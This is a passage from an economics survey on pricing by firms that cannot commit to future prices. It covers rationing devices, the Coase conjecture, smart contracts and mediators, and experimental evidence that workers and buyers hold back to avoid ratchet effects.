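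The scheme makes many willing buyers wait a period, which matters little to the firm if it is patient. In this example, rationing earns more than posted prices only when the weight of the second period is above two thirds. Even at a weight of 0.9, it raises revenue by less than one per cent and recovers about an eighth of what the firm loses by lacking commitment.

Vincenzo Denicolò and Paolo Garella showed in 1999 that rationing can earn more than posted prices, but not how a seller that does not know buyers' values could ration. The device solves that problem. Doval and Skreta compared only mechanisms that leave the firm with a single belief whenever it makes no sale. They conjecture that more complicated mechanisms would not earn more.

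### Why hiding the message weakens the constraints

Consider a buyer with a value of 0.70 in the rationing scheme. She gains 0.29 from buying today at 0.41, and the chance to buy tomorrow at 0.455 is worth only 0.22 to her, so she strictly prefers to buy today. But the device makes her wait with probability 2/3.

If the firm saw the buyer's message, she would have to choose between the two outcomes herself, and she would never choose to wait. When a device chooses instead, only her average gain from each report matters, as in Bester and Strausz's wage contracts.

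The firm could not get the same result from a lottery if it saw who entered. It would know that anyone who stayed out has a value below 0.41, and would offer them about 0.20 in the second period. The buyer with a value of 0.70 would then stay out to get that price.

With two periods, hiding the message cannot hurt the firm. For any given belief, the firm charges the same price in the last period whether or not earlier messages were hidden, so being able to hide them only gives the first-period firm more options. With three periods, the second-period firm also has more options, and the first-period firm may dislike how they are used. Doval and Skreta therefore note that the ranking of the two models is not obvious over longer horizons.

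### Two types and no last period

*Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, *Theoretical Economics*, 2024) returns to a buyer with two possible values, but with no last period. Doval and Skreta find that the seller, who can again hide messages, does "no better and no worse" than if it could only post prices, so the Coase conjecture still applies.

Their revelation principle reduces the seller's problem to choosing which beliefs the mechanism outputs and whether to sell at each of them. They then show that the low type gets no surplus in any equilibrium, which lets them eliminate payments as under full commitment. In the durable-good example, selling at belief p contributes 2p − 3(1 − p) to revenue, as in the rental example. Making no sale at belief p contributes

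0.9 × [U(p) + (5p − 4) × S(p)],

where U(p) is what the firm will earn from the next period on and S(p) is the surplus that a high type will then have. For beliefs below the prior of 0.8, the factor 5p − 4 is negative, because today's firm counts the rents of all 80 high types, as in the rental example.

| Belief | What follows | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a sale today | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | a price of 1.1 tomorrow, then 1 | −0.315 |
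| 0 | a price of 1 tomorrow | −2.70 |

A mechanism that outputs the beliefs 1 and 1/2 earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.315 = 1.07, which is also what the falling prices earn. A mechanism that outputs the beliefs 1 and 0 reveals every type and earns 1.06.

Doval and Skreta show that the firm can never earn more than the posted-price revenue. They solve a problem that favours the firm, letting it choose both today's mechanism and its preferred continuation, provided that the continuation is itself an equilibrium. Even then, the firm earns only what it would from falling prices.

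They also adapt an argument of Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson to show that the firm can never earn less than the posted-price revenue. If a low type never keeps any surplus, a high type can never expect more than 1 from waiting, since otherwise the low type would gain by copying her. A high type therefore accepts any price below 1.1 today in every equilibrium. This guarantees the firm a minimum revenue, and similar reasoning at higher beliefs raises that minimum until it equals the posted-price revenue.

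The hardest step is ruling out more complicated mechanisms. A firm that makes no sale becomes less confident that the buyer has a high value and more tempted to cut its price, so the firm today wants that belief to fall slowly. In their 2020 draft, Doval and Skreta treat the problem as a game between the firm's present and future selves, each with its own belief. A future self could slow the fall by sometimes outputting a third belief, and every earlier self would prefer that. They prove that this never happens in equilibrium, and they say this step is probably where the assumption of two types matters most.

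Adding a last period to the same example makes a large difference. If the firm had only two periods, it could charge 2 in both. Of the 80 high types, 60 would buy in the first period and 20 in the second, for a revenue of 1.2 + 0.36 = 1.56, almost as much as under full commitment. In the second period, 20 high types and 20 low types would remain, so charging 2 would be as good as charging 1. The deadline works like a commitment because the firm has no later period in which to lower the price.

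This no longer holds if there is one more period. With 40 such buyers left and two periods to go, waiting to charge 2 in the last period is worth 0.9 × 20 × 2 = 36, while selling to all of them now at 1 earns 40. The firm would cut its price to 1, and high types would expect it to.

### One item per period and a changing value

Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, ask whether a firm that sells a new unit each period gains by reacting to past purchases when the buyer's value changes. They allow only posted prices, possibly random ones. The firm sets a price p₁ in the first period, then a price p_A in the second if the buyer accepted or p_R if she refused. The buyer's values lie in an interval, and a higher value today makes a higher value tomorrow more likely.

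A firm that could commit to all three prices would want to reward a purchase with a lower price in the second period. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 1 and 2 in each period and independent across periods, with no discounting. The best single price is 1, and charging it twice earns 2. The firm could instead charge 1.5 at first, then 1 after a purchase and 2 after a refusal. A buyer who values today's unit at 1 loses 0.5 on it but expects to gain 0.5 tomorrow, so every type buys twice and the firm earns 2.5. This resembles the earlier example of changing values, in which a committed firm sold the right to a low future price.

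An uncommitted firm sets its prices the other way round. A purchase is good news about tomorrow's value, so the price after a purchase is at least as high as the price after a refusal. Banchio and Yang use this ordering to bound the firm's revenue:

1. They show that first-period buyers are those with values above some cutoff, as long as an extra 1 of value today raises tomorrow's expected value by less than 1/δ. This implies that p_A is at least p_R.
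2. They let the firm commit to any three prices that respect this ordering. Its revenue can only rise, because every equilibrium respects the ordering too.
3. They show that the best such prices have p_A equal to p_R. The virtual value of the second unit rises with the buyer's first-period value, so the firm would like to sell that unit more readily to those who bought the first. If p_A is above p_R, moving the two prices together never lowers revenue.

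With equal second-period prices, purchase history no longer matters, so no equilibrium of the kind they consider earns more than posting the best price for each period in advance. If the distribution of values is the same in both periods, that means charging the one-period monopoly price in both.

An uncommitted firm can still earn less than it would by posting prices in advance. In the earlier example, where low types moved up with probability 0.2, charging 2 in both periods would earn 2.97, but the uncommitted firm's best mechanism earned only 2.67. Posting prices in advance takes some commitment, although Banchio and Yang argue that keeping a single price is easier than honouring a reward scheme.

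### What a surprising refusal means

The bound holds for equilibria that meet a version of the D1 criterion, which Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed in 1987. Under D1, if the firm sees an action it expected no type to take, it must attribute the action to the type with the most to gain from it. The firm therefore attributes a surprising refusal to the buyer with the lowest value and a surprising purchase to the buyer with the highest.

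Banchio and Yang show why they need this by changing their example so that a buyer who values today's unit at exactly 2 will also value tomorrow's at 2. The change affects only a type with probability zero. But if every type buys at 1.5 and the firm believes that anyone who refuses has the value 2, its best price for her tomorrow is 2. The firm then earns 2.5, as it would under full commitment, without having promised anything.

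Under D1, the firm must believe that the refusal came from a buyer with value 1, so it charges less and the scheme no longer works. Doval and Skreta do not impose D1, so the firm in the earlier examples could believe that anyone who refused the mechanism was a high type.

The result also depends on how the two purchases are related. Suppose that each value is 1 or 2 with equal probability and that a buyer who has one value today always has the other tomorrow. Charging 2 both days earns 2 on average. If the firm charges 2 today, and tomorrow charges 1 to those who bought and 2 to those who refused, it earns 2.5 on average, and it will still want to charge those prices then. Using purchase history can also raise profit when the second unit is worth less to someone who already has the first. The bound still holds if the goods are complements, because a first purchase then gives the firm even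 more reason to charge a high price later.

With more than two periods, Banchio and Yang also let the firm commit to a list of prices for all the remaining units. Under stronger assumptions about how values change, every equilibrium that meets their criterion has the same outcome as one in which the firm immediately commits to the monopoly price for each period.

### Long relationships with a fixed type

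When the buyer's type is fixed and the firm sells a new unit each period, the ratchet effect grows with the length of the relationship. Dino Gerardi and Lucas Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, analyse a firm and a worker who may deal with each other forever. The worker has one of two productivity levels, and the firm offers menus of contracts and sees which one the worker chooses. As both sides become very patient, a firm that thinks the worker is probably unproductive offers a single contract for both types and never learns which one it has. Otherwise, the firm begins with terms that drive the unproductive worker away.

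The firm sees each choice in their model, so the model doesn't show whether a device that hides choices would help. Doval and Skreta mention work by Zachary Breig in which random delivery can beat posted prices for a good the buyer needs again each period, even when the buyer has only two possible values for it.

Gonzalo Beccuti and Marc Möller (2018) study a seller who rents out a good for a fixed number of periods, and then let that number grow. Doval and Skreta point out that Beccuti and Möller do not show that the limit is the seller's best equilibrium when there is no last period. The limit and the best equilibrium can differ, as they do for Ausubel and Deneckere's seller of a durable good.

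### What decides between a price and something richer

| Setting | Types | Periods | What the firm sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skreta (2006), durable good | interval | fixed number | the buyer's message | posted prices are best |
| Doval and Skreta, durable good | interval | two | the device's output and any sale | rationing beats posted prices if the firm is patient |
| Doval and Skreta, durable good | two | no last period | the device's output and any sale | posted prices are best |
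| Banchio and Yang, a new unit each period | interval, changing | two | purchases at posted prices | no better than prices set in advance |

The number of types matters because a posted price can copy a noisy device only if enough buyers are indifferent between buying and refusing. With two types, every high type can be indifferent, so some of them refuse and the firm learns no more than it would from the device. With an interval of types, only the buyer at the cutoff is indifferent at any price, so the noise has to come from the mechanism.

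None of these papers solves the case with an interval of types, no last period and hidden messages. The two-period result suggests that rationing could help there, but the firm would have no deadline to protect it, because it could always make another offer. Doval and Skreta left this case for future work.

When the firm and buyers are patient, the firm loses little when rationing delays a sale, but buyers are also more willing to wait for a lower price. With two periods and uniform values, posted prices match full commitment both when the second period has no weight and when it counts as much as the first. In the first case buyers have nothing to wait for, and in the second the firm can make all its sales at the end. Richer mechanisms can do better than posted prices only when the second period's weight is between these two extremes.

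*A Mediator Approach to Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2023) points out that what the firm observes is a modelling choice, which earlier work often left implicit. João Correia-da-Silva studied a durable-good seller that sees only whether the unit is still unsold, and found that the same kinds of rationing are optimal. A seller of a durable good always learns at least that much, because an unsold unit is evidence of a low value. A firm that sells a new unit each period can do better if it never sees the outcome of earlier sales, as when the rental firm cannot recognise its customers.

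## What the repaired principle still assumes

Doval and Skreta's theorems assume that the firm cannot commit to future prices but can commit to the current period's mechanism. The firm runs the mechanism as announced, never sees the buyer's report, and shows the buyer every output it sees. The theorems also assume that no contract lasts beyond the current period, that there is one buyer, and that only the buyer has private information. Relaxing some of these assumptions changes the results, including whether the Coase conjecture holds.

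### A firm that promises not to look

In the two-period selling example, the best mechanism sells at 2 to three quarters of the buyers who report the high value. Suppose the firm runs the device itself and cheats by reading the reports, selling to all 80 high types at 2, and next period charging them 2 again while charging the 20 low types 1. If buyers suspect nothing, it earns 1.6 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 3.22 instead of 2.64. A buyer who gets the unit cannot tell whether a lottery picked her. But high types who expected the firm to read the reports would report the low value to get the later discount, so the mechanism would fail.

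In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study a seller who breaks the rules of an auction whenever no single bidder can detect it. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 6, the seller can tell the winner that someone else bid 9 and charge her 9. The winner cannot check this, so the deviation has an "innocent explanation" (Dianat and Freer 2021, following Akbarpour and Li). In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, which she knows, so the seller cannot overcharge her this way.

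An auction is credible if the seller does best by following its rules. Akbarpour and Li consider revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible one with a single round, and the ascending auction is the only credible one in which bidding honestly is best whatever the others do.

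By this standard, a posted price is credible, but a device that rations buyers is credible only if someone other than the firm runs it. In the selling example, the firm can post a price of 2 instead of using the device, and a coarse quality menu needs no device either. In the two-period sale of a durable good to buyers whose values lie in an interval, the hidden report earned the firm more, but by less than one per cent.

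The repaired principle still assumes that a firm unable to commit to a future price can commit to not seeing buyers' reports. A trusted platform could hide the reports, but if the firm can bind itself to use that platform, perhaps it could also let the platform set next month's price. The difference is that if the platform deletes the reports at the end of the day, the firm cannot recover them, whereas it can break a promise about next month's price by selling through another channel.

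### Outputs that only the firm sees

Doval and Skreta's model assumes that both sides see the mechanism's output. In the selling example this assumption makes no difference, because a buyer who gets no unit can work out that the firm's belief is one half. It matters when several beliefs lead to the same allocation, because the buyer then cannot tell from her allocation what the firm has learned.

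If only the firm saw the output, its next offer would signal what it had learned. The buyer might infer from a high price that the firm had identified her, and a firm that had learned little might want to imitate one that had learned a lot. Doval and Skreta point out that this difficulty arises even in a single sale, and that economists know little about repeated dealings with an informed firm even when it has full commitment. They therefore leave open how private outputs compare with public ones.

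### A contract that stores the report

A direct Blackwell mechanism lasts for one period, and nobody can use the report afterwards. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) let the seller of a durable good use a contract that keeps the report for later periods. The seller can keep or replace the contract each period, so the seller still cannot commit to future terms.

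Take the durable good that is worth 2 to 80 of every 100 buyers and 1 to the rest, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no last period. Brzustowski and colleagues describe a construction in their slides that gives the following contract here:

- At the start, the buyer reports her value to the contract, which does not show the report to the seller. If she reports the high value, she gets the unit at once with probability 7/8, for about 1.23.
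- In every later period, a buyer without the unit gets it with probability 3/13. She pays 2 if she reported the high value and 1 if she reported the low value.

After the first period, 10 high types and 20 low types remain. Later sales are equally likely for both types, so the seller's belief stays at one third for as long as no sale occurs. At that belief, no new contract can earn the seller more than 1, because even a fully committed seller would charge 1 and sell to everyone. The old contract is also worth exactly 1. It sells this period with probability 3/13 at an average price of 4/3, and otherwise leaves the seller in the same position a period later:

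3/13 × 4/3 + 10/13 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.

The seller therefore has no reason to replace it. A high type who reports the low value eventually gets the unit for 1, but the delay reduces her average gain to 0.675. Reporting truthfully gives her the same gain, 7/8 × 0.77 ≈ 0.675. The seller earns 0.7 × 1.23 + 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 1.13.

| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor approaching 1 |
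|---|---|---|---|
| Falling posted prices | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Contract that stores the report | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Full commitment | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The Coase conjecture fails in the second row. Brzustowski and colleagues prove that the seller can always earn an amount that stays above the low value, however quickly it can change its terms. With Doval and Skreta's mechanisms, the same seller earns only what it would by lowering its price over time. The seller cannot commit to future prices in either case, so the difference comes from the stored report. The report gives the seller a reason to wait, because the contract will later charge each buyer her full value, which the seller could not do alone.

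Reports must stay secret for much longer than in a one-period mechanism, and the seller would profit from reading them. A seller who knew the reports of the remaining 30 buyers would immediately charge each her value and earn 4/3 per buyer instead of 1. Deleting the reports would remove that temptation, but the contract's later prices depend on them.

### A mediator who controls all the information

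In *A Mediator Approach to Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Niccolò Lomys and Takuro Yamashita ask what the firm could earn under any rule about who learns what, and when. They represent the rule as a mediator who can commit to anything, collects the buyer's report, and sends private messages to both sides. The firm still offers a new contract each period. Everyone sees the contracts and allocations, and the buyer can withhold her information.

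They give three reasons why new outcomes appear:

- The mediator can store information and disclose it later.
- If the firm offers a contract that departs from the plan, the mediator can delete information that the firm was due to receive.
- After such a departure, the mediator can also steer both sides to an equilibrium that is worse for the firm.

For a durable good and a buyer with two possible values, the seller's best plan starts with a discount for high types. The seller then charges the full high value every period until a deadline, when the mediator reveals the buyer's type. Until then, the seller learns only whether it has made a sale. This reverses the usual Coasean pattern of gradually falling prices. Some sales happen late even when both sides are almost perfectly patient, so the outcome is inefficient and the Coase conjecture fails.

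A seller who expects to learn something valuable soon has less reason to cut its price now. Suppose that 10 high types and 20 low types remain and that the mediator will reveal their types two periods from now. Waiting is worth 0.81 × 4/3 = 1.08 per buyer, while selling to everyone immediately earns 1. If the seller had to wait three periods, waiting would be worth only 0.97, so the seller would cut the price. High types who expect the price to stay at 2 will also pay more at the start, so a seller who will hold its price in one period has more reason to hold it in the period before.

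A mediator with unlimited commitment seems to bring back the assumption that the theory set out to drop. Lomys and Yamashita call their mediator fictitious and use it to find out what is possible under any information structure. They also identify when the seller could carry out the plan without a mediator, by directly controlling what it learns in later periods. This requires more control than Doval and Skreta allow, because a one-period mechanism determines only what the next period's seller learns.

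### Long-term contracts that both sides can change

The two theorems do not cover long-term contracts that both sides can renegotiate. Doval and Skreta expect that a revelation principle for such contracts would also need messages that carry at least the firm's belief, but they warn that other parts of their analysis may not apply there.

The buyer can always keep her current contract, so what happens next depends on that contract as well as on the firm's belief about her. Gretschko and Wambach, in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, call this pair a state and look for states that the firm would not want to renegotiate. A new offer can rule out a state only if it leads to states that would themselves survive renegotiation.

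They apply this idea to a seller who offers different qualities to buyers whose types lie in an interval, and who can renegotiate any number of times at no cost. With full commitment, each type would get its own quality, and only the highest type would get the efficient quality, the one at which an extra unit is worth what it costs. Without commitment, the seller's best plan sorts buyers into groups and gives everyone in a group the same contract, which is efficient for the lowest type in that group.

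The lowest type makes such a contract stable. Suppose that a buyer of type θ values quality q at θq, that quality q costs q²/2, and that types from 0.6 to 0.8 all have quality 0.6. Raising type 0.8 to its efficient quality of 0.8 would add 0.02 of surplus. But if the seller offers efficient upgrades to the whole group, incentive compatibility requires it to charge each buyer the extra cost plus the same fixed amount. Type 0.6 already has its efficient quality and would pay nothing extra, so the fixed amount must be zero. The seller would therefore make no profit from the upgrades and has no reason to offer them.

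With a finite number of types, there are gaps between neighbouring types, and efficient upgrades are always profitable. If the seller's cost also does not depend on the buyer's type, only efficient contracts survive. Gretschko and Wambach take no position on which model is more realistic, but they advise choosing carefully between them when the firm lacks commitment.

### A coin toss that deters renegotiation

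Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, show that a contract can sometimes prevent renegotiation. In their model, a firm cannot see a worker's effort, so it motivates her by paying more after a good result. Once she has worked, but before the result is known, both sides would gain by replacing the risky pay with a fixed salary, because she dislikes risk. If she expects this, she has no reason to work hard.

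In their contract, the worker can privately tell the mechanism that the firm has proposed new terms. The mechanism then tosses a coin and shows only her the result. Depending on the result, her pay under the original contract rises or falls by the same large amount, measured in her utility. If it rises, she rejects the firm's proposal and keeps the improved contract, and if it falls, she accepts the proposal. The firm would lose so much when she rejects that it never proposes new terms. The worker puts in high effort, and the firm earns what it would with full commitment.

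The repaired principle assumes that the old contract stays in force until the worker agrees to give it up. A firm that writes a new contract every period can stop offering the old one, which leaves the worker with nothing to go back to. Attar and colleagues say that for this reason the principle does not in general carry over to settings like Doval and Skreta's.

They also show how a smart contract, a program that carries out its terms automatically on a blockchain, can replace the trusted third party. Blockchain records are public, so the worker first posts a scrambled version of her message that nobody can decode. If the original contract takes effect, she reveals the message, and anyone can check that it matches the scrambled version. The coin toss can be public if she has two messages for reporting a renegotiation, and heads under one means what tails means under the other.

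The same technique would not hide a buyer's report in the selling example. The worker reveals her message only when nothing is left to renegotiate, whereas a buyer who revealed her report after the first sale would tell the firm her type before it set the second price. A direct Blackwell mechanism needs a device that computes its output from a report without ever disclosing the report.

*Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* goes further and argues that blockchain could make contracts impossible to renegotiate. If so, a firm could commit to every future price and earn 3.04 in the selling example. But Attar and colleagues note that smart contracts commonly include functions that let someone pause or change them, because programs contain errors and circumstances change. These functions bring back the commitment problem.

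### More than one buyer

The theorems cover only one buyer, and Bester and Strausz's earlier result fails with several buyers. When buyers' values are related, the firm learns something about the others from each buyer's report. For example, manufacturers that all use semiconductors face the same cost shocks. A supplier that has received a private report from one manufacturer knows more about a second than the second realises, and its next offer to the second reveals part of that report.

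Kwon (2019, *Informed-Principal Problem in Mechanisms with Limited Commitment*) studies this situation in a relationship with no last period, where types are correlated across agents and change over time. Only the designer sees all the messages, which gives it private information. Kwon states a revelation principle for this case and gives sufficient conditions for the designer to do as well as with full commitment. As in other repeated games, the designer sticks to the plan if the future loss from abandoning it would exceed the immediate gain. Kwon assumes the designer can supply an unlimited amount, so the result does not cover single-item auctions.

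Gretschko and Wambach report two results on auctions in which the seller cannot commit. Hannu Vartiainen found that such a seller can carry out only an English auction with no reserve price. Qingmin Liu and coauthors showed that the seller cannot achieve the monopoly outcome, even where a seller facing one buyer could.

When several firms compete for the same customers, a firm can also gain by telling some customers more than others about how its mechanism works. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, by Attar, Campioni and colleagues, shows that such private disclosures support outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot, and that they can raise the payoff a firm can guarantee itself against its rivals.

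### A firm with information of its own

Doval and Skreta's model assumes that everything except the buyer's type is common knowledge. A real firm often knows something its customers do not, such as its costs or the state of demand. Doval and Smolin's *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) analyses such a firm when customers use the same mechanism repeatedly. The firm commits to one mechanism permanently, so the paper does not cover limited commitment. It studies how customers learn what the firm knows, rather than how the firm learns a customer's type.

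In their example, demand is either low or high with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The buyer values the good at 1/2 or 1. The chance that she values it at 1 is one third when demand is low and two thirds when demand is high. In a single sale, the seller can give the good away when demand is low and charge 1.5 when demand is high. A buyer who values the good at 1 thinks demand is high with probability two thirds, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer who values it at 1/2 expects to pay 1/2. Both agree to take part, and the seller collects the whole surplus, which averages 0.75.

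If the seller repeats this mechanism while demand stays the same, the buyer learns the state from her first purchase. She then takes the free good every time or never comes back. Doval and Smolin show that when buyers' values do not depend on the state, the seller can do no better than reveal the state and use the best mechanism for each one. Here the seller charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58 per sale.

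If the firm had private information as well as limited commitment, the analysis would have to track both the firm's beliefs about the buyer and the buyer's beliefs about the firm. Of these, a direct Blackwell mechanism outputs only the firm's beliefs about the buyer.

### A problem that may be too hard to solve

The theorems replace a search over all mechanisms with a maximisation problem, which the economist still has to solve. With two types, the economist can read the solution off a curve, but with ten types, a belief consists of nine independent numbers, and by Doval and Skreta's limit the mechanism needs to output at most 111 beliefs.

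With an interval of types, the quality-menu example was manageable because only the average type under each belief mattered. In the sale of a durable good, the average is not enough. Consider three beliefs under which the average value is 0.5:

| Belief about the buyer's value | Best price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| certainly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 1 | 0.50 |

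The average is the same, but the best price, the revenue, and the buyer's possible gain from waiting differ. Doval and Skreta could still show that a seller facing an interval of buyer types can do better than posting prices, because that requires only one better mechanism.

Long relationships can be hard to optimise even with full commitment. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for computing the best mechanism when the number of periods is fixed and the buyer's circumstances can change in any way. When the number of periods can grow, guaranteeing even slightly more than 7/8 of the best payoff is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm to exist. The best mechanism may depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of periods.

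Their result does not transfer directly to a firm without commitment, which has fewer plans to choose from. In a Markov environment, the economist can also ignore the buyer's past types, but must then find the firm's best choice at every belief it might reach. With many types, there are too many beliefs to check one by one.

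## Whether firms lack commitment and buyers hold back

The theory assumes that sellers reuse what they learn from a customer's purchases and that customers foresee this. Whether purchase records benefit a firm depends on both assumptions. In the two-period selling example, a firm that tracks its buyers earns 3.22 if they don't expect it and 2.64 if they do, while a firm with no records earns 3.04.

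Most of the evidence on foresight comes from workers and factory managers. They face a version of the buyer's problem, because a worker who shows today how fast she is may get a lower rate of pay tomorrow.

### Workers who hide what they can do

Factories that paid by the piece often cut the rate once workers earned too much. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) collects several accounts of this. In one from 1931, a worker fitting brass plates found that he could easily fit more than the usual number, and his workmates warned him that the boss would cut everyone's rate if he did. In another, workers had learned roughly how far their earnings could exceed a normal day's wage before management stepped in. A promise not to cut the rate gave workers little protection, since a manager could reclassify the job or give it to new workers at a lower rate.

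Such accounts don't show how much the workers could have produced, so economists turned to experiments. In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel and colleagues had Chinese students and managers play the roles of firms and planners. Many productive firms chose a low output to avoid a harder target, as the theory predicts, but they were slow to start doing so, and some never did. When the researchers raised the stakes fivefold, more subjects hid their productivity from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and firms made the managers play more strategically but had little effect on the students.

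In a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most of the productive subjects revealed their type straight away, and the subjects who set the quotas rarely used this information against them. Revealing a high type does no harm if nobody acts on it, so the result doesn't show that people fail to foresee a ratchet effect when there is one.

Competition also removes most of the reason to hide ability or a high value. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), a worker chooses high or low output, and the firm then charges the worker a high or low fee for the job. Without competition, a substantial number of able workers chose low output at first. When firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs, this behavior nearly vanished. If a rival will hire an able worker on good terms, her employer can't punish her for revealing her ability. Likewise, a buyer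 who can turn to other sellers has less to lose from showing a high value. The selling example has only one firm, so it leaves out this protection.

Cardella and Depew had participants do actual work instead of choosing a number. They recruited 229 people, mostly students, to stuff envelopes for a university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods at 20 cents an envelope. One group earned that rate throughout, which showed how many envelopes people could stuff. Another group knew that anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period would get only 10 cents an envelope in the second.

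| First period | Fixed rate (42 people) | Rate cut after 29 envelopes (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 34.6 | 29.4 |
| Finished 29 or fewer | 24% | 71% |
| Finished exactly 28 or 29 | 2% | 36% |

About a quarter of the workers would have finished 29 or fewer anyway, so roughly three in five of those who could have beaten the threshold held back. Even the fastest worker had reason to hold back, since someone able to finish 54 envelopes in the first period and 63 in the second would earn $18.40 by stopping at 29 and $17.10 by working at full speed.

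In another version, all seven people in a session lost the higher rate if four or more of them exceeded 29. Average output was then 33.5, close to the most they could produce, because each worker hoped that the others would hold back. When the experimenters let the seven talk for three minutes beforehand, they held back again. A shop that changes its price for everyone based on total sales is in a similar position to the firm in the version without talking. One buyer's refusal barely moves that price, so she gains little by refusing.

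The instructions gave these workers the threshold and the penalty, so they did not have to foresee anything. The experiment shows that people will hide what they can do when they understand the consequence. In a field experiment by Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer, workers at a tree-planting firm had to do a little more of the reasoning themselves. They could get a higher rate later by planting slowly enough in a trial period, and they did slow down.

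### When the incentive is hard to see

In the largest test, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) ran two field experiments in a warehouse whose workers earn a bonus for beating a target speed. For some workers, the firm used their current speed to set their later targets. This gave them a reason to slow down, but they barely reacted.

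The first experiment covered 1,294 new hires. Those who faced the ratchet worked 0.1 per cent more slowly than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A model that Abeler and colleagues fitted to the warehouse's data predicts that fully rational workers would have slowed by at least 5.5 per cent. Bonuses did matter to these workers, since their output rose by 12.5 per cent when the firm first added a bonus with fixed targets to the hourly wage. A second experiment covered 1,447 workers and gave them ten months to learn from experience and from each other. They slowed by 1.0 per cent.

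Abeler and colleagues then gave workers from the same warehouse an online task with two versions of the scheme. When asked how best to respond, 19 per cent of workers mentioned the link between current speed and future pay in the version that copied the warehouse's scheme, compared with 44 per cent in the version that made the link plain. Workers reacted little to the first version, even with feedback, but came close to the rational response in the second. Those who spotted the link online had also slowed down more in the warehouse.

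Three features hid the link between a worker's speed today and their pay tomorrow. The firm described the rule in terms of target speeds and didn't spell out the effect on pay. Working faster today changed what each extra unit of speed would earn tomorrow, and that effect is hard to calculate. The targets also varied for unrelated reasons. Workers who did badly on a short test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were more likely to miss the link.

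An online shopper's situation is more like the warehouse than the envelope room. Shops don't announce that buying at 20 today will raise next month's price, prices move for many other reasons, and the shopper would have to compare her price with someone else's to notice the effect. Abeler and colleagues point out that the value of tracking people online depends on how well those people understand what firms do with the data.

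### Experiments with prices

Few experiments have human buyers face a seller who prices by purchase history. Brokesova and Deck (2014), in *Experimenting With Purchase History Based Price Discrimination*, tested models in which sellers trade over two periods and can charge returning and new customers different prices. In theory, a discount for returning customers is profitable only if customers' tastes change and sellers can commit to the discount in advance. Otherwise, returning customers should pay at least as much as new ones.

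Prices in the experiment moved in the predicted directions between treatments but missed the predicted levels. In *Experimenting with purchase history based price discrimination*, Tolksdorf (2022) replicated the treatment and found prices that were also in line with the predicted levels, although second-period prices seemed to be high because subjects judged them against earlier ones. Some studies of this kind use human sellers and computerized buyers, so they test whether sellers exploit purchase records but not whether buyers foresee it.

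Human buyers plan ahead when prices change over time. In *Purchasing Scarce Products Under Dynamic Pricing*, people decided when to buy from an automated seller. Overall, they behaved much like fully strategic buyers, and they became more strategic with practice. A minority kept buying as if there were no later price. However, the participants didn't have to worry about what a purchase would reveal.

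We can use the selling example to work out how much such a minority matters. Suppose some high types buy whenever the price is no higher than their value, while the others foresee the later price. The firm posts an opening price and then chooses the later price without having committed to it in advance.

| High types who do not look ahead | Revenue with purchase records | Revenue without them |
|---|---|---|
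| none | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| half | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| three quarters | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| nine tenths | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| all | 3.22 | 3.04 |

Short-sighted buyers make no difference as long as they are no more than three quarters of the high types. In equilibrium, 20 of the 80 high types have to refuse the opening price of 2, and there are enough far-sighted buyers to do so. When the short-sighted share is larger, refusals come mostly from low types, so the firm cuts its price to those who refused and profits from those who accepted. It earns more with records than without them only if about 92 per cent or more of high types fail to look ahead. Only about two in five people failed to do so in the envelope experiment, though nearly everyone did in the warehouse.

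### Prices that differ between people

Some personalised pricing creates a ratchet effect, but many personalised prices do not depend on the customer's past purchases. A firm that charges more in rich neighbourhoods gives buyers no reason to buy less today, because refusing an offer would not lower the price they face later.

Machine learning has made personalised prices profitable. In a 2023 study, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra worked with an online recruiting company that sells to employers, training a model on a randomised pricing experiment and what new customers had said about themselves when they registered. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent over the best single price, and more than 60 per cent of customers were better off with them. Because the prices relied on answers given at registration, the study shows that a firm can profit from predicting how much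 customers value its product, but not that it raises prices for people who have bought before.

Audits mostly find price differences but not their cause. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation*, a press release of November 2026, refers to the organisation's investigations of Instacart, the grocery service, and of Uber and Lyft. For the Instacart study, published in December 2025, volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, and it ended the tests that month. Random variation lets a firm learn about overall demand, but it does not make a shopper face higher prices later because she bought something.

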